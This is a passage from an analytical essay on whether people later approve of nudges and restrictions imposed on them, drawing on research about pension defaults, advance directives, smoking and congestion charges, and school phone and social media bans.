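Unlike a general approval rate, a plan made in advance gives the person enforcing it evidence about this particular individual's goals and permission before the override. Having permission beforehand avoids Van De Veer's objection to consent given afterwards. A directive can also set out how staff should treat the patient, including ways to calm a crisis before it gets worse. This might reduce the harm that patients describe even when they agree with the decision.

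But the permission covers only what the person had in mind. One supporter in the bipolar survey approved of self-binding "provided the circumstances have been foreseen". If a patient agreed to a drug and has since developed a heart condition that makes it dangerous, she is refusing because of something her plan didn't account for, and doctors should not enforce the plan just because she is manic when she points this out. If she gives the same reasons for refusing that she predicted when she signed, the case for holding her to the plan is much stronger. A change of values is harder to judge, because a patient may have come to value her manic periods over several years without rewriting her plan.

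Plans can also be wrong from the start. A relative may have pushed for the plan, or the person may have misjudged their own willpower, as the Philippine savers did. Even a sincere plan may be poorly designed. Uhl describes an experiment by Ariely and Wertenbroch in which students who set their own deadlines got worse grades than students whose lecturers imposed evenly spaced ones. Enforcing a bad plan may produce a worse result than ignoring it.

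Expiry dates would help with both problems. If a directive lapsed after two years, the patient would have to decide while well whether to sign it again. If doctors had used it in the meantime, she would make that decision knowing what it was like.

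## Defaults and other nudges

A *default* is the option a person gets if they do nothing. Unlike a signed plan, it takes effect without any decision. If an employer enrols new staff in a pension unless they object, and nearly all of them stay, that doesn't necessarily mean they approve, because people also stay with things when leaving is a nuisance.

Suppose a worker would be $40 better off outside the pension plan, but would pay $60 to avoid dealing with the form. She stays, and all her employer can infer is that being in the plan costs her less than $60. Now suppose she starts outside the plan and joining would make her $40 better off. She stays outside, for the same reason. People switch only when

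gain from switching > trouble of switching,

so leaving is good evidence that a default does not suit somebody, while staying is weak evidence that it does.

### Who stays in a pension

In 2001 the economists Madrian and Shea reported that automatic enrolment raised participation in American workplace pensions among new employees from 49% to 86%. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites this result as an example of nudging in public policy. If the two groups of employees were otherwise alike, 49% wanted the pension enough to sign up for it and 14% disliked it enough to leave. The other 37% would have accepted either arrangement, some mildly in favour of the pension and some mildly against, so the share who preferred to be in the plan could be anything from 49% to 86%.

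Looking at workers who were not enrolled automatically helps to narrow this range. In American figures from NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, about 55% of workers hired before automatic enrolment had joined after two months, and about 80% after 20 months. Most of the late joiners had presumably not got round to it, and would probably have been content to be enrolled on their first day. But figures like these usually cover only workers who are still with the employer, and people who stay in a job for 20 months may be keener to save than those who leave.

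Workers do opt out of a default that takes too much of their pay. *What Happens When Default Rates Are High?*, an article in the pensions trade magazine PLANSPONSOR, describes a firm where three quarters of employees opted out of a default saving rate of 12% of pay. Those who stayed included many people on lower incomes, although the Harvard economist David Laibson told the magazine that such households do not need to save 12%, because Social Security replaces much of their income. An employer who took staying as approval would have concluded that the default suited these workers, when it was probably too high for them.

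In Britain, opt-outs did not rise significantly as the minimum default contribution went from 2% of pay to 5% and then 8%. This may not mean that workers approved of the higher defaults, because opting out also became more expensive, as *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) points out. A worker who opted out gave up an employer contribution of 1% of pay at first and 3% by the end.

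Measured acceptance of a default also depends on when researchers measure it. Some American employers raise each worker's saving rate every year unless the worker objects. An earlier study put acceptance of this default at about 85%, but most of its data ended before the first increase was due, so most of the workers it counted as accepting had not yet had an increase. Choi and colleagues checked whether contributions had gone up in 21 pension plans and found that only 43% of workers accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Acceptance was higher, at 60% to 63%, among customers of the investment company Vanguard.

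### How much trouble it is to leave

The more trouble it is for workers to leave a retirement savings default, the less their staying shows that they approve of it. *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015) puts that trouble at around $2,000 on average for American workers, which would make staying almost meaningless as a sign of approval. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) estimates it at about $250.

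The two estimates differ mainly in how much a worker is assumed to lose by waiting to join. Employers often add money to whatever a worker saves, so someone who doesn't join for a year may seem to give up more than $1,000, which only a large obstacle could explain. Choukhmane points out that a worker who waits can save more later and make up much of what she missed. Waiting then costs her less, so a smaller obstacle could explain the delay. Even a $250 obstacle could keep many people in a plan they would rather leave.

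Defaults seem to affect behavior largely because thinking about the decision takes effort. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Enrolling employees by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% employer match would have. The main reasons were that people put off tasks they would rather not do today and that comparing ways to save takes mental effort. An employee who has never made the comparison has no opinion of the default, so it would be wrong to count her as supporting or opposing it.

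Economists also disagree about whether this trouble should count when they judge a default. Goldin and Reck have studied the problem, which the $60 form illustrates. If the form would take $60 worth of time and worry, the worker is right to stay and forgo the $40. But she may only dread the form, and would say after filling it in that it was $5 worth of bother. Then staying is a mistake that leaves her $35 worse off. She stays in both cases, so her employer can't tell from her behavior whether she is making a mistake.

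In a 2019 draft of the same paper, Choukhmane shows that the verdict on automatic enrolment depends on such judgements. A policymaker who is exactly as patient as the workers and has no special concern for low earners should let workers sign up for themselves, because tax breaks and employer contributions already push them to save too much. A policymaker who is more patient, or who gives more weight to low earners, should enrol workers automatically. The case for overriding workers' impatience therefore relies on the claim that they would give the future more weight if they thought about it calmly. Staying in the plan is not evidence for that claim, because impatient people also put off leaving.

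### What workers do when the default is gone

Choukhmane used Britain's introduction of automatic enrolment between 2012 and 2017 to test whether being in a pension persuades workers that they should save, and so makes them more willing to sign up for the next one. Large employers had to start before small ones, so some workers moved from a firm that had to enrol them to one where they had to sign up. These workers joined the new pension about 13 percentage points less often than people who had come to the same firm from an employer not yet subject to the rule.

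The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 25 points, but it gives no sign that enrolment turned people into willing savers. It also does not show that they regretted being enrolled, since some may have felt they had saved enough for the time being, and others may have assumed that their new employer would enrol them as the old one had.

The long-run effect on savings is also smaller than the jump in participation suggests. Choi and colleagues compared 62,430 people hired at nine American firms in the year after automatic saving policies began with 55,937 hired in the year before. A simple projection from workers' first year would put the average gain at 2.6% of income, but the gain was 0.6% once the researchers accounted for what happened later. Workers who had to sign up themselves gradually caught up, many people left before they were entitled to all their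 employer's contributions, and leavers cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts. A review by Reuter also finds that people financed some of the extra saving with debt.

People who left their jobs with similar balances withdrew at similar rates whether or not their employer had enrolled them automatically. The withdrawals are therefore more likely to reflect a tendency to spend small balances when changing jobs than a delayed rejection of the default. Laibson, who co-wrote the study, still told PLANSPONSOR that automatic features are "a net positive for our workers". These economists used records of what people did with their money, which do not show whether anyone was glad to have been enrolled.

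### Asking people who have just been nudged

Researchers have asked people about defaults more directly in experiments, though with much smaller stakes. In three online experiments with 2,083 people, researchers compared a default that favoured a good cause with the opposite default and with a form that had nothing selected in advance. In the first two, participants imagined fitting out a flat and chose between standard and environmentally friendly appliances. In the third, participants could donate a real bonus of 20 cents to hurricane relief or keep it. They then rated their experience on nine-point scales.

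| Option already selected | Share who donated | Autonomy | Satisfaction with the choice | Threat to freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donate | 44% | 7.92 | 8.02 | 2.95 |
| None | 36% | 7.92 | 7.93 | 2.55 |
| Keep the money | 26% | 7.90 | 7.89 | 2.54 |

The default changed many people's choices without making them feel less in control or less satisfied. They felt slightly more pressure on their freedom but hardly objected to it. Telling people about the default beforehand made little difference to these ratings, although almost half of the people given this explanation in the third experiment could not answer a question about it.

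Some people could still have felt regret that doesn't show in these averages. Compared with the form that had nothing selected, the donation default changed the choice of about 9 people in every 100. If each of those nine had been one point less satisfied, the group's average would have fallen by only 0.09, too little for an experiment of this size to detect. Severe regret among them is unlikely, but mild regret is possible. People may also be poor judges of their own autonomy. The researchers suggest that people tend to see their actions as their own unless they have strong evidence otherwise, so someone swayed by the default might not know it.

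The result is also hard to apply to overrides, because neither default was for the participants' own good. Someone who goes along with a default donation has helped hurricane victims and may feel pleased about that, whereas a worker who goes along with a default pension has less to spend this month and will not benefit for decades.

Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021), in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, found that people expect to mind a default more than they do. They asked online participants to answer a longer questionnaire, which would take five extra minutes for no extra pay. Some participants made the choice, while others only imagined making it. In a study of 454 people who made the choice, 61% took the longer version when it was preselected, compared with 45% when nothing was. The two groups reported similar autonomy and satisfaction.

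A larger study by Wachner and colleagues, with 1,322 people, compared imagined and real choices. People who imagined the default after reading an explanation of how it worked expected less autonomy than those who imagined a neutral form (3.69 versus 3.90 on a five-point scale). People who actually faced the default reported no loss of autonomy, with or without the explanation. But in this study the default did not significantly change what the full group chose, so the absence of a loss is less informative. Participants also rated their satisfaction before they could have spent the extra five minutes, so the ratings measure how the choice felt, not whether people later endorsed it.

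### Choosing again without the default

If people keep a default only because switching is a nuisance, its effect should largely disappear once they have to choose afresh. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this in *Warning* (2015) with advance directives, the documents in which people say how they want doctors to treat them when they are dying. Readers of the *New York Times* and former students of Carnegie Mellon University filled in hypothetical directives. (The paper gives the number of participants as both 758 and 1,027.) Half received a form with the life-prolonging answers already ticked, and half received one with the answers that prioritized comfort already ticked.

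The researchers told some people about the defaults before they filled in the form and others only afterwards. Both groups learned that other participants had received the opposite default, so they had no reason to take their own default as advice. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. The table gives the average share who chose comfort over five life-prolonging treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes.

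| | Comfort already ticked | Prolonging life already ticked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told afterwards: first form | 47% | 30% | 17 points |
| Told afterwards: second form | 47% | 36% | 11 points |
| Told beforehand: first form | 51% | 41% | 10 points |
| Told beforehand: second form | 54% | 45% | 8 points |

About two thirds of the default's effect remained among people who learned of the default afterwards. The effort of switching cannot easily explain this, since they had to answer every question again. Perhaps they wanted to be consistent, or the first form had led them to think of reasons for its default answers.

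The defaults had no clear effect on answers to a more general question about the aim of care. On the first form, around 80% put relief from pain ahead of a longer life, whichever default they had. People seem to have had a firm view of what they wanted overall, but not of what it implied for dialysis. When people's answers about dialysis depended on the form, the fact that they kept those answers the second time can't show which default was right, because people with the opposite default kept theirs too.

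Loewenstein and colleagues' results concern people's choices, not their opinion of whoever designed the form. A patient might keep her answers and still resent not being told about the default before she gave them.

### "As judged by themselves"

Surveys in several countries find that most people approve of common nudges, but people can approve of a nudge without approving of having been nudged themselves. A woman who already saves plenty may support automatic enrolment because she thinks her colleagues need it. Wachner and colleagues cite earlier research in which people saw help with other people's decisions as acceptable and even necessary, but help with their own as unwelcome interference. Approval surveys could therefore overstate how many people would endorse being nudged themselves. They could also understate it, because people who only imagine a default may expect to lose more autonomy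 than they actually would.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who made nudging popular, proposed that a nudge should leave choosers better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) illustrates the test with invented people. Edna is a professor who thinks she should join her university's pension plan but never gets around to it. She is very glad when the university enrols her automatically. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and gruesome pictures on cigarette packets help him quit. Both wanted the result before the nudge, and both approve afterwards.

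Mary's case is harder because she prefers whichever health insurance plan her employer gives her, whether it is a cheap one with limited cover or a more expensive one with better cover. She will judge that she is well off with either plan, so her employer cannot use the test to choose between them. Sunstein accepts this and says that employers should then look directly at which plan is better for people, or at what well-informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. The test would still rule out a plan that Mary came to dislike.

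The economist Robert Sugden, to whom Sunstein was replying, doubted that the test was much use even outside cases like Mary's. He agreed that it makes sense for people who admit to a lack of self-control, but thought that few people do. For everyone else, the test seems to rely on the preferences they would reveal if they made no mistakes, as though each person had a rational agent trapped inside an error-prone shell. Sugden saw no good psychological basis for this picture. A cafeteria's layout can change what people eat even if they are making no error, and then there may be no hidden preference for the designer to serve, only the designer's own judgment of what is good for them.

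Sunstein answered the point about self-control with a quick online survey, in which 70% of about 200 people agreed that they had some issue with it. The question began by saying that many people believe they do, which may have encouraged them to agree. People can also admit to a weakness for cake without wanting a cafeteria to hide it. Sunstein accepts the label of paternalism, but compares nudges to a satellite navigation device, which gives directions on the assumption that they are better than the driver's own but lets the driver choose the destination.

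The comparison works for Edna, who had chosen her destination, but not for Mary, who never had one. Sunstein tells readers what each of them thinks, but a real employer sees two people who stayed with the default and say they are happy with it. To find out which of them is like Edna, the employer would have to ask people what they want before enrolling them. Sugden seems right that the test offers little guidance where people have no prior view, and the experiment with advance directives suggests that people can lack one even in decisions about how to die.

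### What people would pay to stop the letters

In the best measurement of what people think of a nudge after living with it, inertia kept most opponents from opting out. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, studied letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to use less. The letters are meant to cut pollution as well as bills, so they are only partly for the recipient's own good. A gas company in New York State sent up to four of them to each of about 10,000 randomly chosen households in the winter of 2014–15. Households could opt out by telephone, but only 16 had done so by the following September.

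The researchers then asked recipients to make a series of choices between money and another winter of letters. Someone who chose four more letters and a $9 cheque over a $10 cheque alone valued the letters at $1 or more, while someone who chose a $9 cheque alone over the letters and a $10 cheque was willing to give up at least $1 to avoid them. The company carried out one randomly drawn choice, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

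Recipients valued another winter of letters at about $2.80 on average, and one in five valued it at $9 or more, but 34% valued it at zero or less. In an earlier draft of the study, over half of that 34% were close to indifferent, but about 15% of all respondents would give up at least $1 to avoid the letters, and about 6% would give up $9 or more.

Only about a quarter of households answered the survey. Even if all the households that didn't answer had welcomed the letters, roughly 700 would have been happy to go without them, compared with the 16 that opted out. Most disliked the letters too mildly for a phone call to be worth the trouble, as the rule about switching predicts. The people who would give up $9 to avoid the letters are harder to explain, because a short call should be less trouble than losing $9. Perhaps they had not noticed the number on the letter, or kept meaning to call.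 A company that used its opt-out rate to measure disapproval would have put disapproval at less than 0.2%.

Recipients also had costs that evaluations of such schemes usually ignore. A household that saves gas may have to buy insulation or sit in a colder room, and some people felt guilty or under pressure. What people would pay for the letters reflects all of this, because they weigh the costs against the money they expect to save. In J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a summary of the final results, these costs come to about $2.10 per household. With them included, the letters produced a gain to society of $0.77 per household. Without them, the gain would appear to be

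$0.77 + $2.10 = $2.87,

or almost four times as much. Allcott and Kessler calculate that the same omission might overstate the gains from all such programmes by $620 million.

The scheme still did more good than harm on average, and Allcott and Kessler estimate that sending letters only to households likely to value them would double the gain. Asking people to sign up would work less well, because inertia would stop many people who like the letters from signing up, much as it stops those who don't like them from opting out.

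### When a nudge improves choices

A nudge that pushes the average person's choices in the right direction can still leave people worse off if it influences the wrong people. *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out when nudges help, using a model in which shoppers may overvalue a product, such as a sugary drink, and a warning label changes how much they are willing to pay for it by amounts that differ from shopper to shopper.

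Small errors do little harm, because they only affect people who were nearly indifferent about buying. Larger errors lead more people to make the wrong choice, and some of those choices are worse mistakes. In a simple version of the model, with fixed prices and no tax, the harm is therefore proportional to the average of the squared errors, which splits into two parts:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors.

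The variance measures how much errors differ between people. A nudge helps only if it reduces the sum of the two parts, so lowering the average error is not enough. Suppose one shopper pays no attention to health and overvalues the drink by $1.00, while another is careful and values it correctly.

| | Inattentive shopper's error | Careful shopper's error | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
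| No label | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.50 | 0.50 |
| Label puts off only the careful shopper | $1.00 | −$0.80 | $0.10 | 0.82 |
| Label puts off only the inattentive shopper | $0.20 | $0.00 | $0.10 | 0.02 |

Both labels reduce the average error from 50 cents to 10, so they would look equally successful in a study that measured only average effects. But the first label increases the harm by more than half, because the careful shopper now turns down drinks she would have been right to buy, while the second removes nearly all of the harm. If the government already has a tax that corrects the average error, a label helps only if it makes people's errors more alike.

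Allcott and colleagues measured these effects in two online experiments, one on fuel economy labels for cars and one on health labels for sugary drinks. An earlier version of the paper describes how they estimated each person's error. For cars, they compared what people would pay with the fuel costs implied by their own driving. For drinks, they relied on survey questions about nutrition and self-control, which requires stronger assumptions. They then measured how much each label changed what people would pay.

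All the labels reduced demand for the less efficient car or the sugary drink, but they also increased the variance of people's errors. The drink labels had more effect on people who made smaller errors without them, like the first label in the table. Without a tax, the drink labels were slightly beneficial overall and the car labels slightly harmful. With an ideal tax, both were harmful overall. Graphic health warnings reduced demand more than enlarged nutrition facts did, but were worse overall. The exact figures probably don't apply outside these experiments, since nobody was really leasing a car, but the same problem could arise wherever a nudge affects people unequally.

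Making a nudge stronger can also change who responds to it. *Identifying Inattention and Active Choice in Incomplete Social Assistance Takeup* (2025) models ways to get more families to use WIC, an American food programme for low-income mothers and young children. Under one of its two measures of welfare, strengthening a nudge to take part beyond a modest level does harm, because the extra families who join lose more than others gain. Under the other measure it does not, so the conclusion depends on how economists infer what taking part is worth to a family.

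The 12% pension default may have had a similar fault. Most workers opted out, and those who stayed at 12% included people with little need to save so much. To check a default for this problem, an employer would need to know who stays as well as how many, and to ask some of them what rate they would have chosen if there had been no default.

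## Bans, taxes and enforced breaks

People can't opt out of a ban or an enforced break the way a worker can leave a default pension, so their compliance isn't evidence that they approve. Under a smoke-free law, a smoker can't light up at the table, and a pupil whose phone is in a locked pouch has to wait until the end of the day. Researchers therefore mostly have to ask people what they think before the rule starts and again once they have lived with it.

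Support for a rule is often higher after it takes effect than before, for at least three reasons. People may learn that they lost less than they feared, which corrects a mistake behind their objection. They may gain because the rule restricts everyone else too, which none of them could have arranged alone. Or they may get used to the rule and stop minding it without learning anything new. Support gained in this last way is weak evidence for a rule, since people can get used to bad rules too.

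| Why support rises | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| People learn that the loss is small | Opinion shifts soon after the rule starts, most of all among those who feared it most |
| Everyone else is restricted too | Support depends on enforcement, and few people would accept the restriction alone |
| People get used to it | Support keeps rising long after people know what the rule is like, and a stricter version meets fresh opposition |

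### Smokers and smoke-free laws

Before France banned smoking in restaurants, 53% of smokers supported the idea. According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law*, their support reached 77% about a year after the law and 88% after about five years. If the same smokers had answered each time and no supporter had turned against the law, the share of the original non-supporters who came round in the first year would be

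(77.4 − 52.8) / (100 − 52.8) = 52%,

and 74% after five years. But people who quit are no longer counted as smokers. They were probably keener on the law than those who carried on, so their leaving should have lowered support among the remaining smokers.

The change can also be fast. *One year of smokefree bars and restaurants in New Zealand* reports that smokers' support for smoke-free pubs and bars rose from 22% in November 2004 to 42% in April 2005. The law took effect between those dates. Each national survey had only 750 respondents. If a quarter of them smoked, the 20-point rise has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

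A jump within five months looks like learning. Smokers found out what an evening in a smoke-free bar was like, and perhaps that stepping outside was less bother than they had expected. Some may also have enjoyed the cleaner air, which they could not have got by putting out only their own cigarettes. The later rise in France is harder to explain this way, because after a year most smokers must have known what a smoke-free meal was like. Getting used to the law, or a general turn against smoking, explains that rise better. Support among French non-smokers, who had nothing to give up, also rose from 80% to 90% and then 94%.

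Smokers may support these laws because they protect other people, rather than because they endorse having their own choices overridden. In New Zealand, the share of the public who thought bar workers had a right to a smoke-free workplace rose from 81% in 2004 to 91% in 2005.

Support for a restriction doesn't always rise after it begins, either. The review *Public support for smoke-free policies in outdoor areas and (semi-)private places* found 12 studies that measured support before and after a policy began, in places such as university campuses and hospital grounds. Support rose significantly in six and did not change significantly in the other six, including two in which it fell at first and then recovered. Smokers' support increased over time in all but one study. Only one of the 12 studies had a comparison site without the policy, so the rest can't separate the effect of living under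 a rule from a wider change in opinion.

### Happier after a tax

A tobacco tax leaves smokers free to smoke but raises the price. In *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, Gruber and Mullainathan (2002) matched tax rates in the United States and Canada with surveys of self-reported happiness. They used people's other characteristics to predict who was likely to smoke, then compared how taxes were related to happiness among likely smokers and among everyone else. This comparison removes the effect of anything that made both groups happier at the same time. Predicting who smokes also means that people who quit because of the tax stay in the comparison.

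In both countries, higher taxes were associated with greater happiness among likely smokers. Gruber and Mullainathan think this result fits smokers who are inconsistent over time, always meaning to stop tomorrow but wanting a cigarette today. A tax should only have made smokers poorer had they been content with their habit. For inconsistent smokers, a high price works rather like the self-imposed bans that some gamblers sign, although the smokers did not choose it themselves.

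This is indirect evidence about endorsement. Someone can be happier because they quit and still resent the tax, and an average gain can hide losses among people who kept smoking and paid more. The gain may also have come from something other than smoking less, such as governments spending the revenue on services that likely smokers used more than other people did.

### The Stockholm congestion charge

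Stockholm began charging drivers to cross into or out of the inner city in January 2006. The charge was about €2 per crossing at peak times, up to €6 a day, according to *The Stockholm congestion charges*. It was meant to relieve traffic, so it overrode drivers' choices mostly for one another's benefit. Although this makes it a poor example of paternalism, it illustrates how people can welcome a restriction on everyone that they would refuse to accept alone.

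Suppose a driver values her time at €15 an hour. If she alone has to pay €2, the traffic doesn't change and she is €2 worse off. If everyone has to pay, enough drivers may stay away to save her ten minutes, worth €2.50, and she comes out 50 cents ahead. She could consistently oppose a charge on her alone and support one on everyone.

Stockholm introduced its congestion charge as a trial, despite public opposition and the mayor's promise not to introduce one. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* reports that the political row made attitudes even more hostile before the trial, and that opinion changed quickly once drivers saw the very large drop in congestion. ACCESS Magazine (2016) reports that 54% supported the charge in the last poll during the trial. In the referendum that followed, 52% voted in favour.

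Drivers seem to have learned that the collective gain was real, so two of the explanations probably worked together. But comparing the trial with the last poll before it can exaggerate how much experience changed people's minds. Support had fallen significantly between 2004 and 2005, while politicians were fighting over the charge, so some of the later rise may have been a recovery from an unusually low point.

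Later events suggest that drivers had accepted a particular charge more than the principle of charging. *The Swedish Congestion Charges* records that Stockholm raised its peak charge by 75% in January 2016 and extended the system to a bypass. Gothenburg, which had introduced charges in 2013, raised its peak charge by 22% in 2015. *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that public support then declined slightly. Support may have fallen because people had got used to the old price, or simply because a higher price is a worse deal.

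Oslo, Bergen and Trondheim also introduced road tolls despite public opposition. Support rose afterwards in all three cities, but reached a majority only in Bergen. A politician who expects support to grow after a rule is introduced may well be right, but most people may still dislike the rule.

### Four weeks without Facebook

Laws affect everyone at once, so it is hard to tell whether a person has learned something or is benefiting from other people's compliance. An experiment can restrict some people while leaving their friends unrestricted. In 2018, Hunt Allcott and other economists recruited 2,743 American Facebook users through advertisements on the site. They asked each user how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks around the midterm elections, then paid a randomly chosen group to do it.

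The break raised people's reported well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement. People who had taken it also wanted less money to stay off Facebook for longer, so they apparently expected to miss it less. Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* reports that most intended to use Facebook less. Several weeks after the experiment, they were using it 22% less than the comparison group, but only 5% had kept their accounts deactivated.

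Other people's compliance can't explain this, since the participants' friends were still posting. The researchers thought at least some of the effect was learning or "detox" from addiction. Someone who learns she can keep up with friends by telephone has corrected a mistake, whereas someone whose craving has faded after four weeks now wants something different. Nearly everybody went back to Facebook, so the break seems to have persuaded people that they had been using it too much, but very few that they should give it up.

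Participants in this study answered an advertisement, named a price and received money, so nobody's choice was overridden. The results also leave out the people most opposed to giving up their accounts. People may judge a break they agreed to much more favourably than one forced on them.

### Phones collected at the classroom door

The best test of a compulsory break is a trial by Sungu, Choudhury and Bjerre-Nielsen with nearly 17,000 students at ten colleges and universities in India. They randomly assigned groups of students either to carry on as usual or, according to Knowledge at Wharton, to put their phones in a box at the start of each lecture. According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *A new RCT on banning smartphones in the classroom* (2025), students under the ban became substantially more supportive of phone restrictions than the others, saw greater benefits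 in them and had less desire for unrestricted use.

The trial is much stronger evidence than a rise in support after a law because it had a comparison group. Both groups experienced the same public arguments about phones over the same months, but only one had to hand over their phones. However, everyone in a lecture lost their phone together, so the trial can't separate the effect of what students learned about themselves from the benefit of sitting among people who weren't scrolling.

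Better grades probably did not win the students over. The average gain was 0.086 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 53rd percentile, too little for most students to notice. Silicon Canals reports a larger gain of 0.161 among students with weak earlier grades. The researchers found no significant change in overall well-being. Perhaps the students noticed quieter lectures or found an hour without a phone easy.

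American schoolchildren have faced stricter phone rules, often for the whole day, and their opinions depend heavily on which rule the question describes. In an October 2025 survey of nearly 400 teenagers, 76% preferred some restriction on phones during the school day (Saavedra, Rapaport and Silver, 2026, *Survey*). In a Pew Research Center survey that month, only 41% supported banning phones in class (Education Week, 2026). Support for an all-day ban was 17%, according to Good Morning America.

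By 2026, 64% of high school students supported a ban during class, and Center for Digital Thriving's *Behind the Bans* (2026) notes that support was higher in schools that already had bans. Experience with the bans may have raised support, as in India, but schools may also be more likely to adopt bans where pupils object less. Most pupils still opposed all-day bans.

Adults are more enthusiastic. In Saavedra and colleagues' survey, 93% of adults who answered about a teenager in their home wanted at least a ban during class. Scripps News' *Support for cellphone bans in schools reaches new high, survey finds* (2026) puts the figure for American adults in general at 77%. Neither figure measures whether any pupil has come to endorse a ban.

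### Minding it less

In *A year later, what teens tell us about school cellphone bans*, Silver, Rapaport and Polikoff compared teenagers' answers from October 2025 and May 2026. The share who said the restrictions made them less happy fell from 48% to 27%, mostly because more said the restrictions made no difference. Teenagers seem to have lost less than they expected, but schools also enforced the rules less strictly by May, so some may have minded less because they had got their phones back.

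Silver and colleagues suggest that initial resistance need not deter school leaders who are considering limits on other classroom screens. This goes further than their evidence allows, because pupils who say a rule no longer affects their happiness don't necessarily endorse it, and pupils' tolerance of a loosely enforced rule is a poor guide to how they would react to a stricter one.

Bans are easier to enforce when phones are locked in magnetic pouches until the end of the day. In *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026) compared American schools that adopted these pouches with similar schools that did not. Teachers at the schools with pouches reported that the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%. Pupils' well-being fell by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first year, but two years later it was about 0.16 higher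 than it would otherwise have been. Suspensions rose by about 16% at first, but this effect faded. Average test scores hardly changed.

A bad first year followed by an improvement suggests that pupils adjusted, but the group of pupils also changed. Each year the oldest left and younger ones arrived who had never been allowed a phone at that school. The schools being measured changed too, because only those that adopted pouches early had used them long enough to show later effects. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate changes over time from differences between schools that adopted in different years. A school that surveyed pupils at the end of the first year would probably get a less favourable verdict than one that waited, but some of the pupils who disliked the pouches most would have left before a later survey.

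Allcott and colleagues also report a national survey in which about 1,800 pairs of parents and children judged a policy of locking phones away all day. On a scale from −1 (oppose) to 1 (support), parents averaged 0.37 and children −0.35. The children opposed the policy even though they expected it to modestly improve test scores, friendships and mental health. Few attended schools that used pouches, so most were judging a policy they had not experienced. Their answers still show that persuading people a restriction will do them good may not be enough to make them want it.

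Interviews suggest that some pupils come to support phone bans because they see new friendships forming. The Center for Digital Thriving spoke to 61 people aged 14 to 22 in spring 2026, and a 14-year-old boy said of his school's ban, "People are making new friends." This benefit depends on everyone being without a phone, because a pupil who put away only his own at lunch would still have had no one to talk to. Others described conflict with staff over enforcement, losing tools they used for learning, and worry about reaching their families in an emergency. These problems affect pupils whether or not they have made new friends.

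### Australia's under-16 law

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. *Early days, early insights* (2026), by the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports a survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15, conducted shortly before the law took effect and again about three months later.

| Effect of the law on them | Expected beforehand | Reported at three months |
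|---|---|---|
| Negative | 43.8% | 19.9% |
| Positive | 19.3% | 11.5% |
| None | 29% | 65.4% |

Most children who had accounts before the law still had them afterwards, so many had lost nothing, and their later reports don't show that they had worried too much. The share of all children with an account on a restricted platform fell only from 52% to 42%, and children said they used social media as often as before. Fewer children reported help or harm than had expected it, which is what we would expect from a law that had barely begun to work. Among children who did report help or harm, 63% reported harm, nearly as high as the 69% who expected harm among those who had expected either effect.

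Access to social media remained common months after Australia's under-16 ban began. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, of whom 105 had kept or created at least one account since the law began. Their daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in 2024.

There are some signs that children care whether others are off social media too. The share who thought that children without social media were missing out fell from 43% to 36%. One teenager felt "not missing out as much" because more friends were now off it. Another, whose friends still had Instagram, said, "It's unfair just because I follow the rules I miss out." If children tolerate the law because it restricts everyone, weak enforcement is hardest on those who obey it. eSafety warns that public discussion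 of the law may instead have caused the change in attitudes, since so few accounts had gone.

Parents' support for the law barely changed, from about 69% before it took effect to 68% three months later. On average, parents thought the right age for an account was about 15, while children thought it was 13.6.

eSafety did not ask the children in either survey whether they supported the law, though it plans to ask in later ones. Without an answer from before December 2025, those surveys will show how many children approve but not how many objected first and then changed their minds. Children who have since turned 16 would be especially worth asking, because they can have accounts again and no longer have a personal stake in getting the law repealed.

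## When the override produces its own approval

Suppose teenagers who actually lost their accounts under the Australian law turn 16 and say they are glad they did. They may have learned that they were better off without social media. But teenagers who kept their accounts might be just as glad they kept them, because people tend to come to approve of whatever has happened to them.

In its extreme form this objection is false, since many people never come to approve of the override. Of the involuntary patients in Gardner and colleagues' study who denied at admission that they needed hospital, 61% still denied it after discharge. But a milder version is still damaging, because if overridden people approve of the override no more often than similar people approve of being left alone, their approval gives no reason to prefer the override.

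### Asking both groups

Researchers can check for this by asking both the people who were overridden and the people who were left alone. In an invented example, 200 people refuse the same treatment, and doctors randomly choose 100 of them to treat anyway. A year later, 70 of the treated people approve of having been treated, and 75 of the others approve of having been left alone. Leaving everybody alone would have won slightly more approval than treating everybody, but someone could not tell this from the 70% approval among treated people alone.

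At least 45% of these people would have approved of either outcome, because 70% and 75% add up to 45 points more than 100%. Subtracting one rate from the other cancels them out:

approval of the override − approval of being left alone
= share who would approve only of the override − share who would approve only of being left alone
= 70% − 75% = −5 points.

An override with a low approval rate can therefore have a better case than one with a high rate.

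| Approve of the override | Approve of being left alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | −5 points |
| 70% | 30% | +40 points |
| 40% | 10% | +30 points |

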